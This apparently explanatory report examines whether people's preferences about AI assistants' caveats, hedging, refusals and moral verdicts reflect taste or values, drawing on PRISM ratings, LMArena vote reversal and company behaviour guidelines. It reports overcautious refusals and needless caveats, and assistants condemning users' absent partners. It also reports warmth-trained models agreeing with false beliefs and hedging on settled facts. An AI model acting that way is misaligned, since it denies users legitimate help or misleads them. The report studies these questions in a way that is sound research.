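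Opening a refusal with an apology has since become rare in some models. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90 percent of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologized in at most 4 percent. OpenAI's refusals also became more judgmental over this period, while Anthropic's were already strongly judgmental in the oldest model tested. A user who finds newer refusals preachier could be reacting to the missing apology, which is plausibly just a matter of manners, to the added judgment, which is not, or to both.

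These results come from requests that a safety classifier labelled unsafe, including requests about violent crime. They don't show how often models lecture people who ask ordinary questions, or how often models add a moral remark to a full answer, as in the hiker's case. The researchers also didn't test how users reacted. Some users may welcome an ethical reason, since participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues preferred refusals that came with an explanation.

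### People who ask for a verdict

Other people go to an assistant for moral judgments. *Who's in Charge?* used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Among other things, it rated the potential for users to adopt the assistant's moral judgments in place of their own. The rating was "absent" if the assistant helped the user clarify their own values, "moderate" if the user regularly relied on it to decide what was right, and "severe" if the user systematically handed moral judgment over to it.

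Anthropic estimates that roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations are severe cases and about 1 in 210 are moderate. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe cases daily. The estimates come from a classifier whose ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

In the moderate and severe cases, users almost always asked for the verdict themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong" and "who is right", and they rarely objected to it. The assistant most often judged other people in the user's life, and next most often the user's own behavior. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and sometimes told users to leave them.

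A user who asks for a judgment of their own conduct gives the assistant permission to judge it, which largely answers the objection that it has no standing to do so. The user can't give that permission for a partner, who isn't there to dispute the user's account of the relationship. It can still be right to criticize someone who is absent, since a person in an abusive relationship may need to hear that it is abusive. But the assistant has heard only one side, and the person it blames may never learn of the accusation.

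The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgments got a thumbs up more often than average. Those with signs that the user had in fact made a judgment at odds with their own values, often expressions of regret, got one much less often than average. Users may therefore approve in the moment of verdicts that some of them later wish they hadn't accepted.

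The ratings don't show that people liked the verdicts themselves. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and people who leave ratings may differ from other users. The researchers also couldn't see how the same users would have rated an assistant that left the question for them to answer. Many of the reported verdicts went against partners, relatives or opponents, so users may simply have enjoyed hearing that they were right.

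Researchers could separate these explanations by giving people an unfavorable verdict they had asked for. Someone who wants an honest judgment should accept "Yes, you treated her badly" if the reasons are good, while someone who wants agreement would mark it down. A person who accepts the verdict can still dislike preachy answers without being inconsistent if they think an assistant should judge people only when asked. PRISM participants marked answers down both for giving definite opinions and for declining to give any, and they may have had similar conditions in mind for when an assistant should give an opinion.

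The rating scale in *Who's in Charge?* reflects the researchers' belief that people must discover their values for themselves. It rates helping users find their own values as safe and regularly giving moral verdicts as a risk. Someone who thinks a good adviser should say plainly when a person is wrong might rate the same conversations differently.

The researchers also tested whether a preference model, which scores answers as a reward model does, would favor disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts meant to elicit such answers, generated 32 responses to each, and had the model choose among them. Its choices did not much change the share of disempowering answers. But the language model that classified the answers sometimes labeled two with identical advice differently, only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". The researchers list this as one reason the true effect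 may be smaller than they measured.

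## Whether these preferences track people's values

The more people hold these preferences for moral reasons, the more often developers are wrong to treat them as style. Several surveys, experiments and sets of ratings give some evidence of how many people do, though almost none were designed to measure this.

### Why choices can't separate taste from values

Let a person's weight on hedging, w, be the number of points that extra hedging adds to their rating of an answer. It is negative for people who dislike hedges. In a simple model,

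w = s + kv

Suppose the weight a person gives to hedges is s + kv, where s is the person's taste, v is how strongly they hold some value, such as respect for people's own decisions, and k is how much that value affects their reaction to hedges. Someone with s = −2 and kv = 0 has a weight of −2, and so does someone with s = 0 and kv = −2. A researcher with a perfect record of both people's choices would find the same weight for each, and couldn't tell from it whose reaction came from taste and whose came from the value.

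Comparing many people doesn't solve the problem. The variance of w, which measures how widely people differ, has three parts:

Var(w) = Var(s) + k²Var(v) + 2k Cov(s,v)

The covariance in the last part is positive if people who hold the value more strongly also tend to have a stronger taste for hedging. Suppose k is positive, the first two parts equal 1 each, and the correlation between taste and value is 0.5. The last part is then 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the total is 3. A third of the variance comes from taste and a third from the value. The remaining third comes from the correlation between them, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

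Measuring the value directly would not fully separate its influence from that of taste. In this example, the value alone could predict 75 percent of the variance in w, and so could taste alone, because the two are correlated. A negative correlation can make the value's influence look smaller. If the correlation were −0.5, the total variance would be 1 and the value would predict only 25 percent of it.

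In the model, a preference can also encode a value in two senses. People hold the preference because of the value if k isn't zero, and the preference varies with the value across people if w and v rise and fall together. If k is zero but taste, s, rises and falls with v, the preference varies with the value although nobody holds it for that reason. If k is 1 but s falls by one point whenever v rises by one, the value affects everyone's preference, but a survey would find no link between the two.

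Expertise and context matter too, so a fuller model is

w = s + kv + ae + c

where e is the person's knowledge of the subject, a is its effect, and c is the effect of the context, such as whether the question concerns a recipe or an operation. These four terms can overlap in six different pairs. Context has one advantage for researchers, though. They can show the same person several contexts and watch w change while the person's tastes and values stay much the same.

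### Refusals and caution in the PRISM ratings

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* provides the most detailed evidence on ratings. Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu analysed 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 PRISM participants. Kirk and colleagues had shown participants up to four answers to each opening prompt, so the team could compare one person's ratings of different answers to the same prompt.

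The team counted caution markers and refusal language in each answer. Caution markers included "be careful", "seek professional help" and "it is important to note". Refusal language included "I cannot provide", "I am sorry, but" and disclaimers such as "as an AI". The table shows how much a rating changed on average when an answer had one standard deviation more of a feature, with the other features held constant, and how far individuals differed from that average.

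| Feature | Average change in rating (points) | Spread between people (standard deviation, points) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | 4.39 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | 1.97 |
| Caution markers | +0.05 | 0.99, not clearly above zero |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | −2.14 | 3.43 |

The last row matters most for the argument about values because people differed over refusal language by more than its average effect. If the weights people give it follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of participants would rate an answer higher for containing such language. The spread hardly changed when the team controlled for conversation type and prompt length. Values could explain the disagreement that remains, but so could taste or expertise.

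The team found no clear sign of stable differences between people in their preference for caution markers. This is weak evidence against a deep division over caveats, in which fans and critics could cancel out to give an average near zero. It is weak because the list of caution markers also includes words such as "risk", "safety" and "respectful", so an answer about road safety would count as cautious even if it contained no warning. PRISM's 50-word limit would also have kept any caveats short.

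The penalty for refusal language was 1.18 points smaller in conversations about controversial topics than in conversations where participants could choose any topic. This could reflect a value if some participants believe that an assistant shouldn't take sides on issues such as abortion. Others may just have expected less of an answer. The difference may also arise because the list of refusal phrases includes "I do not have personal opinions", which can introduce a full and neutral answer on a controversial topic but is more likely to replace an answer elsewhere.

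After each conversation, participants also rated their favorite answer on several qualities, including safety. Caution markers had almost no link with perceived safety (a standardized coefficient of −0.01, where 1 would be a very strong link), so people who want safe assistants didn't seem to recognize safety by these phrases. Most of the chosen answers scored high for safety, with an average of 85 out of 100, so the phrases had little room to raise the score.

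Refusal language had a slightly stronger link with values. Of the twelve features that Chen and colleagues measured, it best predicted whether an answer seemed to reflect the participant's own values. Answers with more refusal language seemed to reflect those values less, though the coefficient was only −0.08. This result may have more to do with disclaimers than with refusals, since an assistant that disclaims all opinions can hardly reflect anyone's.

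### Stated priorities and what people reward

Before their conversations, the participants rated how important qualities such as safety, factuality and helpfulness were to them. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who cared more about a quality also rewarded it more. The result depended on how the researchers measured the quality in an answer.

They measured each quality in three ways. The first used the words in the answer, such as caution markers for safety. The second combined all twelve text features in whatever way best predicted people's impressions. The third used only the reputation of the model that wrote the answer, meaning how other participants had rated that model on the quality. The figures below are the extra points a participant gave for a quality when they ranked it one standard deviation higher among their priorities.

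| Measure of the quality | Average for seven qualities | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the answer | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Combination of text features | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Reputation of the model | 0.85 | 0.88 |

People who put safety first clearly favored models with a reputation for safety (0.88), but they didn't clearly favor answers with more caution markers (0.32, not clearly different from zero). A researcher who only counted caveats might wrongly conclude that these people ignored their own priorities. However, reputation has a statistical advantage because it averages many people's impressions, which makes it less noisy than a word count.

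People who gave safety a higher priority seemed to penalize refusal language slightly less, by 0.40 points for each standard deviation increase in safety priority. This difference could easily be due to chance, especially since the team tested many such pairs. Even if the estimate is accurate, it is small compared with the 3.43-point spread between people, so most of the disagreement over refusal language must come from something other than how highly people ranked safety in the survey.

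Participants who thought it important for an AI to reflect their values gave less credit for length, a link nobody had predicted. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports a related pattern in the PRISM data, where people with this attitude put less weight on reasoning in an answer and more on curiosity. These results are the nearest thing to a direct test because they connect an attitude about values to the form of an answer. But the survey item doesn't measure v, because it asked whether an AI should share the participant's values, and a devout participant and a secular one could both say yes.

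No survey item measured dislike of risk or views on paternalism. Wanting "safe" answers isn't the same as disliking risk. Complaints in the written feedback might have helped, as they had with length. People who asked for shorter answers in early conversations gave less credit for length in later ones. But the team found complaints about refusal or evasion from only 3 percent of participants, too few to run the same test.

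### Participants who gave moral reasons

The rules that PRISM participants wrote for an ideal AI are better evidence that values motivate some people. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Julia Sepúlveda Coelho and Scott Hale coded all 1,500 sets of rules and found that 162 mentioned guardrails, a category that covers warnings, refusals and content restrictions. Of the participants who wrote these, 106 wanted guardrails, 38 rejected them, and 18 gave mixed or unclear answers.

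Many of the reasons were unrelated to wording. Opponents wrote about censorship and free speech. One participant wanted users to judge for themselves what was offensive, and several would have accepted guardrails that users could override after a warning. Another participant described an assistant refusing to help rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, and saw such refusals and warnings as false concern. Supporters wrote about preventing harm to users and other people.

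In a related and more common complaint, 18% of participants said they didn't want an AI to push them towards a position. Some feared bias, but others wanted the AI to "leave the decision to the human", which is a claim about autonomy. For these people k is very unlikely to be zero, so the premise that some people have moral reasons for such preferences seems safe to accept.

It is less clear how many people have such reasons. Only 11 percent mentioned guardrails, but respondents wrote just a few sentences about whatever came to mind, so those who didn't mention guardrails may still care about them. Two people who independently coded a sample of the rules also agreed only moderately (kappa 0.49). Someone who rejects guardrails in principle may still choose the answer with a warning when it is the better of the two.

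### General quality and shared preferences

The strongest evidence that values play a small role in these preferences comes from the PRISM comments that Yao and colleagues classified. Only 11.4 percent of the comments mentioned agreement with the participant's values, fewer than the 17.4 percent that mentioned fluency. The researchers conclude that preferences mainly reflect the general quality of a response.

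That conclusion is reasonable for choices between whole answers but less secure for refusals, because a moral objection to a refusal can look like a complaint about helpfulness. Chen and colleagues found that refusal language predicted low helpfulness better than any other feature did. The reasons people rated as important to their choices also followed their impressions of an answer much more closely than its measurable features.

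If values divided people sharply over how assistants should answer, training on each person's own ratings should help a great deal. Kirk and colleagues tested this in their PRISM-X experiment by training one model on everybody's ratings and another on the same ratings plus a learned profile of each user. The 530 returning participants talked to both without knowing which was which, and to an ordinary model with no PRISM training.

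After the conversations, participants rated the model with pooled training 4.33 points higher than the ordinary one on a 100-point scale, and the personal model 5.78 points higher. Three quarters of the personal model's improvement therefore came from preferences that a single model could serve, and personalization added only about 1.5 points.

This is evidence against large differences between people, but less clearly evidence against the preferences reflecting values. A value that everyone holds equally has zero variance in the formula. If all 530 people had an equally strong moral objection to being lectured, the pooled model could learn not to lecture, and personal data would add nothing.

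The gain may also have been small because data were scarce. PRISM participants typically had six conversations, from which Chen and colleagues could barely estimate individual weights. A general model correctly ranked 65.8 percent of pairs of unseen answers. The most useful personal information was what people had written about length, formatting and refusals in other conversations. Adding it raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better general model raised it by 1.11 points.

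PRISM-X also used a language model to grade each conversation from 1 to 10 for "opinionatedness", meaning how far the assistant committed to clear positions instead of hedging. With length and other traits held constant, opinionatedness had no clear effect on ratings, while each extra point for specific, tailored content raised ratings by almost 5 points. Participants were slightly more likely to rank a more opinionated model first. Hedging seems to matter much less than whether an answer fits the question. But the average effect could also be near zero if some people liked firm positions about as much as others disliked them.

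### Ratings that change

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings may not reflect any settled preference (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had scored the same or nearly the same exchange twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of those pairs, or 20 percent. One participant rated an identical reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

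Another participant asked whether Kanye West was a good role model and rated the same neutral answer 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers suggest that the answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on which thought came to mind. If so, one person can hold both attitudes to hedging that the partition would assign to two different kinds of people.

The team then classified 44 cases in which the prompt, the model and the answer were identical. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25, formed a judgment on the spot in 14, misread or misunderstood the task in 4, and had a genuine but unsettled view in only 1. These proportions don't apply to PRISM ratings in general, because the researchers chose the 44 cases for their inconsistent scores.

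Unstable ratings make values harder to detect even where they matter. A standard formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

A measurement's reliability is 1 if it always gives the same result and 0 if it is pure noise. Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weight on refusal language from two random halves of that person's conversations, and the two estimates correlated at only 0.017. After the usual correction for using half the data, an estimate from all of a person's conversations would have a reliability of about 0.03. Even if the true correlation between that weight and a perfectly measured value were 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.09, which most readers would dismiss.

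People's general statements about what they want are much steadier than their ratings of single answers. Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants the rules those participants had written two years earlier, and 92 percent agreed that the rules still described what they wanted, even though the share who used language models every day had risen from 5 to 32 percent. It is easy to agree with one's own old statement, and nearly half of the participants edited theirs when given the chance, but most of the edits were small. People may know fairly well how they want an assistant to behave and still rate single answers erratically.

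The errors can also skew in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. A researcher who looked only at average ratings could mistake some of this inconsistency for tolerance of risk.

### Shared opinions and balanced answers

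A defender of the partition might cite an experiment in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026). The researchers first measured the extroversion of 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and their opinions on a topic, such as higher taxes for the rich. Each person then discussed the topic with a version of GPT-5 that the researchers had randomly instructed to argue for or against it, and to be extroverted or introverted.

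People trusted the assistant more when it shared their opinion, and found it more competent, warmer and more satisfying to talk to. A matching personality had no such benefit. In a joint analysis, the standardized effect on trust was 0.22 for matching opinions and −0.07 for matching personality. The position the assistant argued apparently mattered more than its manner, which fits the idea that values and style are separate and that values are the part to worry about.

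The experiment supports that idea less than it seems to. Extroversion isn't one of the five features, and an introverted assistant can be blunt or full of caveats. The researchers also tested whether people like an assistant that resembles them, a narrower question than whether they have preferences about its manner. Introverts liked the introverted assistant less than extroverts did, perhaps because the introverts wanted a partner who would keep the conversation going. Preferences about caution could work the same way. A timid climber might want a bold adviser, and a study that looked only for matches would miss that preference.

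The result for competence also complicates the finding about general quality. The researchers assigned the assistant's position at random, so sharing its opinion must have caused some of the increase in perceived competence. Participants who call an answer competent or helpful may partly be agreeing with it.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing preferences about form. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on issues such as abortion and gun control, then had them rate answers to politically loaded questions from Reddit. Some answers argued for one side. Others gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. The table shows average approval, from 0 to 1, for answers that GPT-5.4 wrote in each form.

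| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Gives both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People on opposite sides of the issue largely agreed about the balanced answer, and each side's approval was only 0.06 lower for it. On average, then, a liking for balance doesn't depend much on which side a person takes. This result counts against the view that every preference about the form of an answer follows political values.

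Some issues were exceptions to the average. Balanced answers lowered approval by 26 percent among conservatives on abortion, and by 14 percent among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers for its content rather than its style, saying "There are not two sides of this coin". Another liked that Grok had stated its answer on gun control immediately, without sugar-coating it, which could reflect a taste for directness, agreement with the answer, or both.

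A balanced answer gives no verdict, but it isn't quite a hedged answer, since each paragraph can argue its side with full confidence. The study is therefore more relevant to whether an assistant should take a position than to its use of words such as "may" and "probably". It also suggests that a person's reaction to the same form of answer can change with the issue, which a single score for directness would hide.

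### An experiment that would measure values

No published study seems to have tested whether Schwartz values or moral foundations, two good measures of people's values, predict a liking for hedges, caveats or refusals. Shalom Schwartz's theory distinguishes ten basic values, including self-direction, security and conformity, and moral foundations theory covers concerns such as care, fairness and authority. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) used five moral foundations to study how people reason about acceptable uses of AI, such as digital medical advice, but accepting a use is different from liking how an assistant words its advice. Attitudes to risk and paternalism would be even more relevant, and none of the studies above measured them.

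A general values questionnaire wouldn't be enough to test whether these preferences track people's values. Yao and colleagues compared participants' Schwartz profiles with the values the same people ranked as important in specific situations. The profiles matched the situational order of pairs of values about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Priorities also changed with the topic, with participants ranking conformity above self-direction on questions of law and social justice but far below it on personal life choices. An experiment on caveats would need to ask about paternalism in the specific situation, for instance whether an adviser should try to talk an experienced adult out of a dangerous climb.

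Participants could answer these questions a few weeks before the main task, so that thinking about autonomy doesn't influence their ratings. They would then rate pairs of answers that have the same facts and length but differ in one feature. Repeating some pairs later would measure how stable each person's weights are. The four tests for a dislike of caveats could supply many of the variations.

The most useful variation would change who bears the risk. A caveat could warn hikers that they might fall, or that they might start an avalanche onto other people. A dislike of extra text should apply to both warnings, while an objection to paternalism applies only to the first. In the simple model, the weight is s + kv when the risk is the reader's own and s when it falls on others. Subtracting the second weight from the first removes s, the taste term, and leaves kv.

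| Participant | Weight on a caveat about own risk | Weight on a caveat about risk to others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes extra text | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Objects to interference | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Dislikes extra text and objects to interference | −5 | −2 | −3 |

Researchers can distinguish the first two participants by the difference between their ratings of the two caveats, but not by their ratings of the first caveat alone. However, a participant who cares a lot about strangers may welcome the second caveat for that reason, so the difference could combine two values. The difference also removes the effect of expertise only if the participant knows as much about one danger as about the other, which the researchers would have to check.

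The study might need only about 390 participants. If the true correlation between attitudes to paternalism and the difference is 0.2, and each person rates enough pairs to give the difference a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.14. A study of that size would have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Most of the effort would go into collecting many ratings from each person, which PRISM, with its six conversations per person, didn't do.

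If attitudes to paternalism predicted the difference, values would explain part of the dislike of caveats. If they also predicted the weight people put on warnings about other people, taste and values would overlap, and the researchers could estimate how much. If they predicted neither, and people's weights stayed stable when they saw the pairs again, developers would have a much better case than they do now for treating caveats as a matter of style.

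## Training and personalizing on these preferences

Developers can't wait for the results of such an experiment, because any assistant they release will handle caveats in some way. When a hiker votes for the answer without caveats, a developer can treat that vote as a stylistic preference, an expression of values, or a mistake.

| The developer treats the vote as | What the developer does | What the hiker gets |
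|---|---|---|
| Style | Adapts later answers to the hiker | Fewer caveats, perhaps about medicines as well as mountains |
| Values | Keeps the default unless the hiker asks for a change | The same caveats as everyone else |
| Error | Deletes or reverses the vote before training | An assistant trained to favour the answer the hiker rejected |

The vote is identical in every row, so the outcome depends on what the developer already thinks about caveats.

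### Overruling one preference and adapting to another

Movva and colleagues treated voters' preference against refusals as an error and another preference as style. They took up to 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which the losing answer had refused a request, typically a toxic one, and swapped the winner and the loser. They then trained a small reward model on the altered data and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9 percent to 46.2 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the model trained on the original votes did much worse than chance. Accuracy in other areas, including mathematics and following instructions, did not clearly change.

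Reversing votes is a stronger step than deleting them. Suppose 88 of 100 voters prefer an unsafe answer to a refusal. The Bradley-Terry formula puts the unsafe answer about 2 points ahead. If the developer deletes the votes, the reward model gets no data about that pair, whereas reversing them all puts the refusal about 2 points ahead, as though 88 people had chosen it.

A good reason to overrule these voters is that the people an unsafe answer might harm don't get a vote. But that reason doesn't apply to every vote against a refusal, since most of the ethical refusals in Pasch's analysis responded to prompts that a moderation tool hadn't flagged. Movva and colleagues changed only the comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest. Deciding how many comparisons to change requires a judgment, which the software can't make, about which requests an assistant should refuse.

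The same correction also changes how models rank. When the team recalculated LMArena's ratings with the reversed votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 112-point lead means winning about 66 percent of the time against a model that was previously an even match.

For personalization, the team chose the preference for paragraphs or lists, which they judged to carry little risk. They fitted an average model to the less active half of the raters in Community Alignment. They then used up to 16 conversations from each of the more active raters to estimate how much that person differed from the average on this feature. This improved predictions for the person's other conversations by up to 1.1 percent on AUC, a measure of how well a model separates winning answers from losing ones.

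The gain is small even though raters disagreed more about this feature than about any other. Their individual weights on it had a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature. In a standard model of this kind, the share of an estimate that comes from a person's own choices, rather than from the group average, is

τ² / (τ² + e²)

where τ is the spread between people and e is the error in measuring one person. If e were 0.4, a rater's own choices would count for 52 percent of the estimate for paragraphs and lists, but only 23 percent for the next feature. For caution markers in PRISM, where Chen and colleagues found no clear spread between people, the share could be close to zero, and everyone would get nearly the same assistant.

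### Where hedging and caveats would fall

Movva and colleagues suggest that developers find the features people disagree about, decide which are acceptable to personalize, and collect data on those. Software can find the disagreements, but someone still has to decide which are harmless.

The team would personalize response style, and hedging looks like style, so a developer could easily approve personalizing it. But the team also warns that the dislike of uncertainty in HH-RLHF could teach a model to avoid expressing any doubt, and notes earlier findings that training on that dataset makes models overconfident. A preference against hedging could therefore qualify for personalization because it concerns wording, and also for correction because it misleads people.

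Recording a preference as a style setting could lead an assistant to give the wrong answer. The hiker who considered a night outside 4 times as bad as carrying a tent is better off with a plain "yes" when the assistant is 90 percent sure the hut is open, and chooses it. If the assistant is only 60 percent sure about the next hut, a plain "yes" has an expected loss of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, compared with 0.6 for a hedge. An assistant that had recorded "likes plain answers" would still say "yes". It needed to learn how this hiker weighs a night outside against carrying a tent unnecessarily, which a style setting doesn't record.

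The risk of dropping caveats depends on the topic. Dropping them from recipes is about as risky as dropping bullet points, but dropping them from advice about avalanches or drug interactions is riskier. A developer who has to approve or reject "fewer caveats" for all topics at once will make the wrong decision for one of these kinds of topic.

### What the companies write about values

Developers' guidelines for how their assistants should behave treat several of these features as questions about how to treat people. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists needless caveats and unrequested moralizing among the failings of an overcautious assistant. It also directs Claude to lean towards a person's autonomy when they ask about a legal activity that endangers only themselves. The winter climb nearly fits that description, but it could also endanger volunteer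 rescuers.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and human agency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that a model that decides for itself what a person truly wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse".

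OpenAI gives the example of someone about to send an angry email. The model may point out that the sender could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction that they will change their mind as a decision they have already made. By the same approach, the model would warn the hiker about the avalanche danger and then help, which is close to what a soft paternalist would want.

The update also removed most of the Spec's detailed guidance on style, on the principle that style should adapt to people's preferences. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an exception for objectivity. Users can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it thinks they would like to hear it. OpenAI therefore treats preferences differently depending partly on whether users stated them or the model inferred them.

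Other rules in the new Spec limit what a model may infer from someone's behaviour. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference, and inferred preferences should never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. Under these rules, a hiker who wrote "skip the warnings" about one ridge would still get a warning about mixing painkillers. That would prevent some of the worst mistakes the partition can cause, even if the hiker's reason for disliking warnings remained unknown.

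OpenAI's rules on style and honesty can conflict over hedging. If the hiker's past choices favour firm answers, the style rule supports "yes, it's open". But OpenAI's account of honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, which supports "probably". OpenAI presumably wants honesty to take priority, in which case hedging isn't entirely a matter of style even under its own rules.

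Mowshowitz similarly objects to what OpenAI called style. OpenAI cut back material that included sections headed "Love humanity" and "Be curious", and he argues that loving humanity is not a stylistic preference a company can drop.

Companies also have their own interests in these features. OpenAI (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among the aims of an earlier Spec, which is a reason to keep a disclaimer that no user wants. The Spec also describes intended behavior, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow it.

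### What the settings let people change

ChatGPT's settings menu mostly covers tone and formatting. In *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, Komando (2026) lists seven base styles: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Users can also set four characteristics to more, default or less: warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. The menu has a control for the feature that Movva and colleagues judged safe to personalize, but no separate control for hedging, caveats, refusals or moral commentary.

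Some of those features may change anyway when a user picks a base style. Komando describes Candid as giving direct, honest feedback and recommends Efficient to people who prefer short answers to honest ones. If that is accurate, a user who picks a tone is also choosing how plainly the assistant will criticize a bad plan. Komando adds that ChatGPT by default starts its assessment of a plan with a compliment, and that this leads people to read the criticism that follows too kindly.

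Komando also assures readers that the settings change tone and not accuracy. She attributes only a narrower assurance to OpenAI, that the chosen personality affects how ChatGPT talks to the user, while the emails, résumés and posts it writes follow the user's instructions. This would keep a Cynical assistant from insulting a client in an email, but it doesn't settle whether a Friendly assistant and a Candid one would give the hiker the same advice about going in February.

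Users can go further by writing standing instructions. Online Journalism Blog's *Using personalisation makes every AI chat less risky and more effective* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude all accept them. It recommends that people describe their values and goals, choose a tone, and set thresholds for uncertainty. A hiker could type "be brief" and "don't tell me whether to go" without anyone having to classify either as style or values. However, the hiker would have to know what to ask for, and the second instruction doesn't specify whether the AI should mention a danger the hiker has overlooked.

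### When training on tone changes the substance

The experiment on warmth by Ibrahim and colleagues, since published in *Nature*, is the best evidence that developers can't assume a model's manner is separate from its substance. Models trained to be warmer made more mistakes and agreed more often with false beliefs. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) reports that models trained to be colder were as accurate as the originals, so the damage wasn't an effect of retraining for tone in general.

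One of the team's examples is a question about whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model answered yes and called the evidence overwhelming. The warm version answered that opinions differ, and that some people believe in the landings while others have doubts. This hedge didn't reflect any new uncertainty about the landings. The researchers had trained the model to be friendlier and, at least in this case, the result was also less direct about a plain fact.

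The researchers changed the models by training them, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to a tone menu, which may work through instructions. But a company that trains on its users' ratings could produce the same effect by accident if people rate warm answers higher.

The cold models are also the closest thing to a test of directness, because their training answers were direct and concise as well as unemotional. Their accuracy is reassuring for anyone who wants a blunter assistant, but it doesn't show that directness leaves advice unchanged. A model can get every fact about the ridge right and still be more likely to recommend the climb. A developer could check by giving the models the same risky plans, with the same facts, before and after training and comparing how often they recommend going ahead.

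The closest evidence on caution comes from training on principles instead of tone. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) wrote a set of principles based partly on Claude's constitution and had a model generate its own training questions from them. The questions came in pairs that differed in one important fact that changed the right response, such as whether someone had given permission. The same model then judged its own answers.

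| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out harmful requests (score) | 22.6 | 14.8 |
| Completing matching harmless tasks (score) | 76.6 | 76.7 |
| Refusing harmless prompts that sound harmful | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The model became more careful about harm without refusing more harmless requests. The two kinds of caution can evidently change separately, so a user who finds an assistant overcautious isn't necessarily asking for a more dangerous one. The experiment didn't test caveats. The method was also sensitive to details. When the team rewarded answers only for following the general principles, without question-specific criteria, the score for carrying out harmful requests rose to 26.7.

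### Sorting by consequence

A developer could judge each caveat by what happens if the assistant leaves it out, rather than by whether caveats are style. Under the rule q × h > c, a caveat is worth including when its chance of helping (q) times the harm it could prevent (h) exceeds the effort of reading it (c). Suppose a caveat in a recipe and a caveat in advice about hiking a ridge both have a q of 0.02 and a c of 1. If the worst the cook faces is stinging eyes from chopping chillies, with h at 5, then q × h is 0.1, and the assistant can safely drop the caveat for anyone who seems to dislike caveats. If h is 100 on the ridge, q × h is 2, and a few votes against caveats are a poor reason to remove that one.

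This approach needs no theory of why the hiker dislikes caveats. It also suits training, because developers could write pairs of questions like those in *SIGMA*, where a hiker asks about hiking a ridge alone and then about hiking it with a ten-year-old.

The main weakness of sorting by consequence is that choosing h still requires a value judgment. Some hikers give freely chosen risks no weight, so a developer who sets h to 100 has taken a side against them. Sorting by consequence can't avoid this judgment, but it does make the disagreement easier to see, whereas calling caveats a style setting hides it. A developer could publish the weight given to risks people take for themselves, and critics could argue about the number.

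The approach also requires knowing the consequences in advance, and few people would have guessed that friendliness would affect answers about the moon landings. For changes made by training, developers would have to measure the side effects before they could sort anything.

### Asking people for their reasons

Preference data leave out people's reasons, so an assistant could ask for them. After the hiker has twice chosen an answer without caveats, it might ask whether the warnings were too long, already familiar or unwelcome. OpenAI's Spec allows such questions. Cornelißen reports that the model should state its assumption or ask when a matter is unclear or sensitive, or when a mistake could have serious consequences. In the Spec's example, an assistant that automatically pays bills checks with the user first if the payee's bank details have changed.

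However, people don't reliably report their own reasons. Movva and colleagues found that raters' written explanations were often brief or noisy, and people who score the same answer differently each time may have no settled reason to report. Questions also take time, which will bother people who dislike caveats for slowing them down.

A more serious objection concerns privacy. "I don't want anyone telling me how to live" is a statement of values, so an assistant that collects such statements is building the kind of profile that made people wary of personalizing values in the first place.

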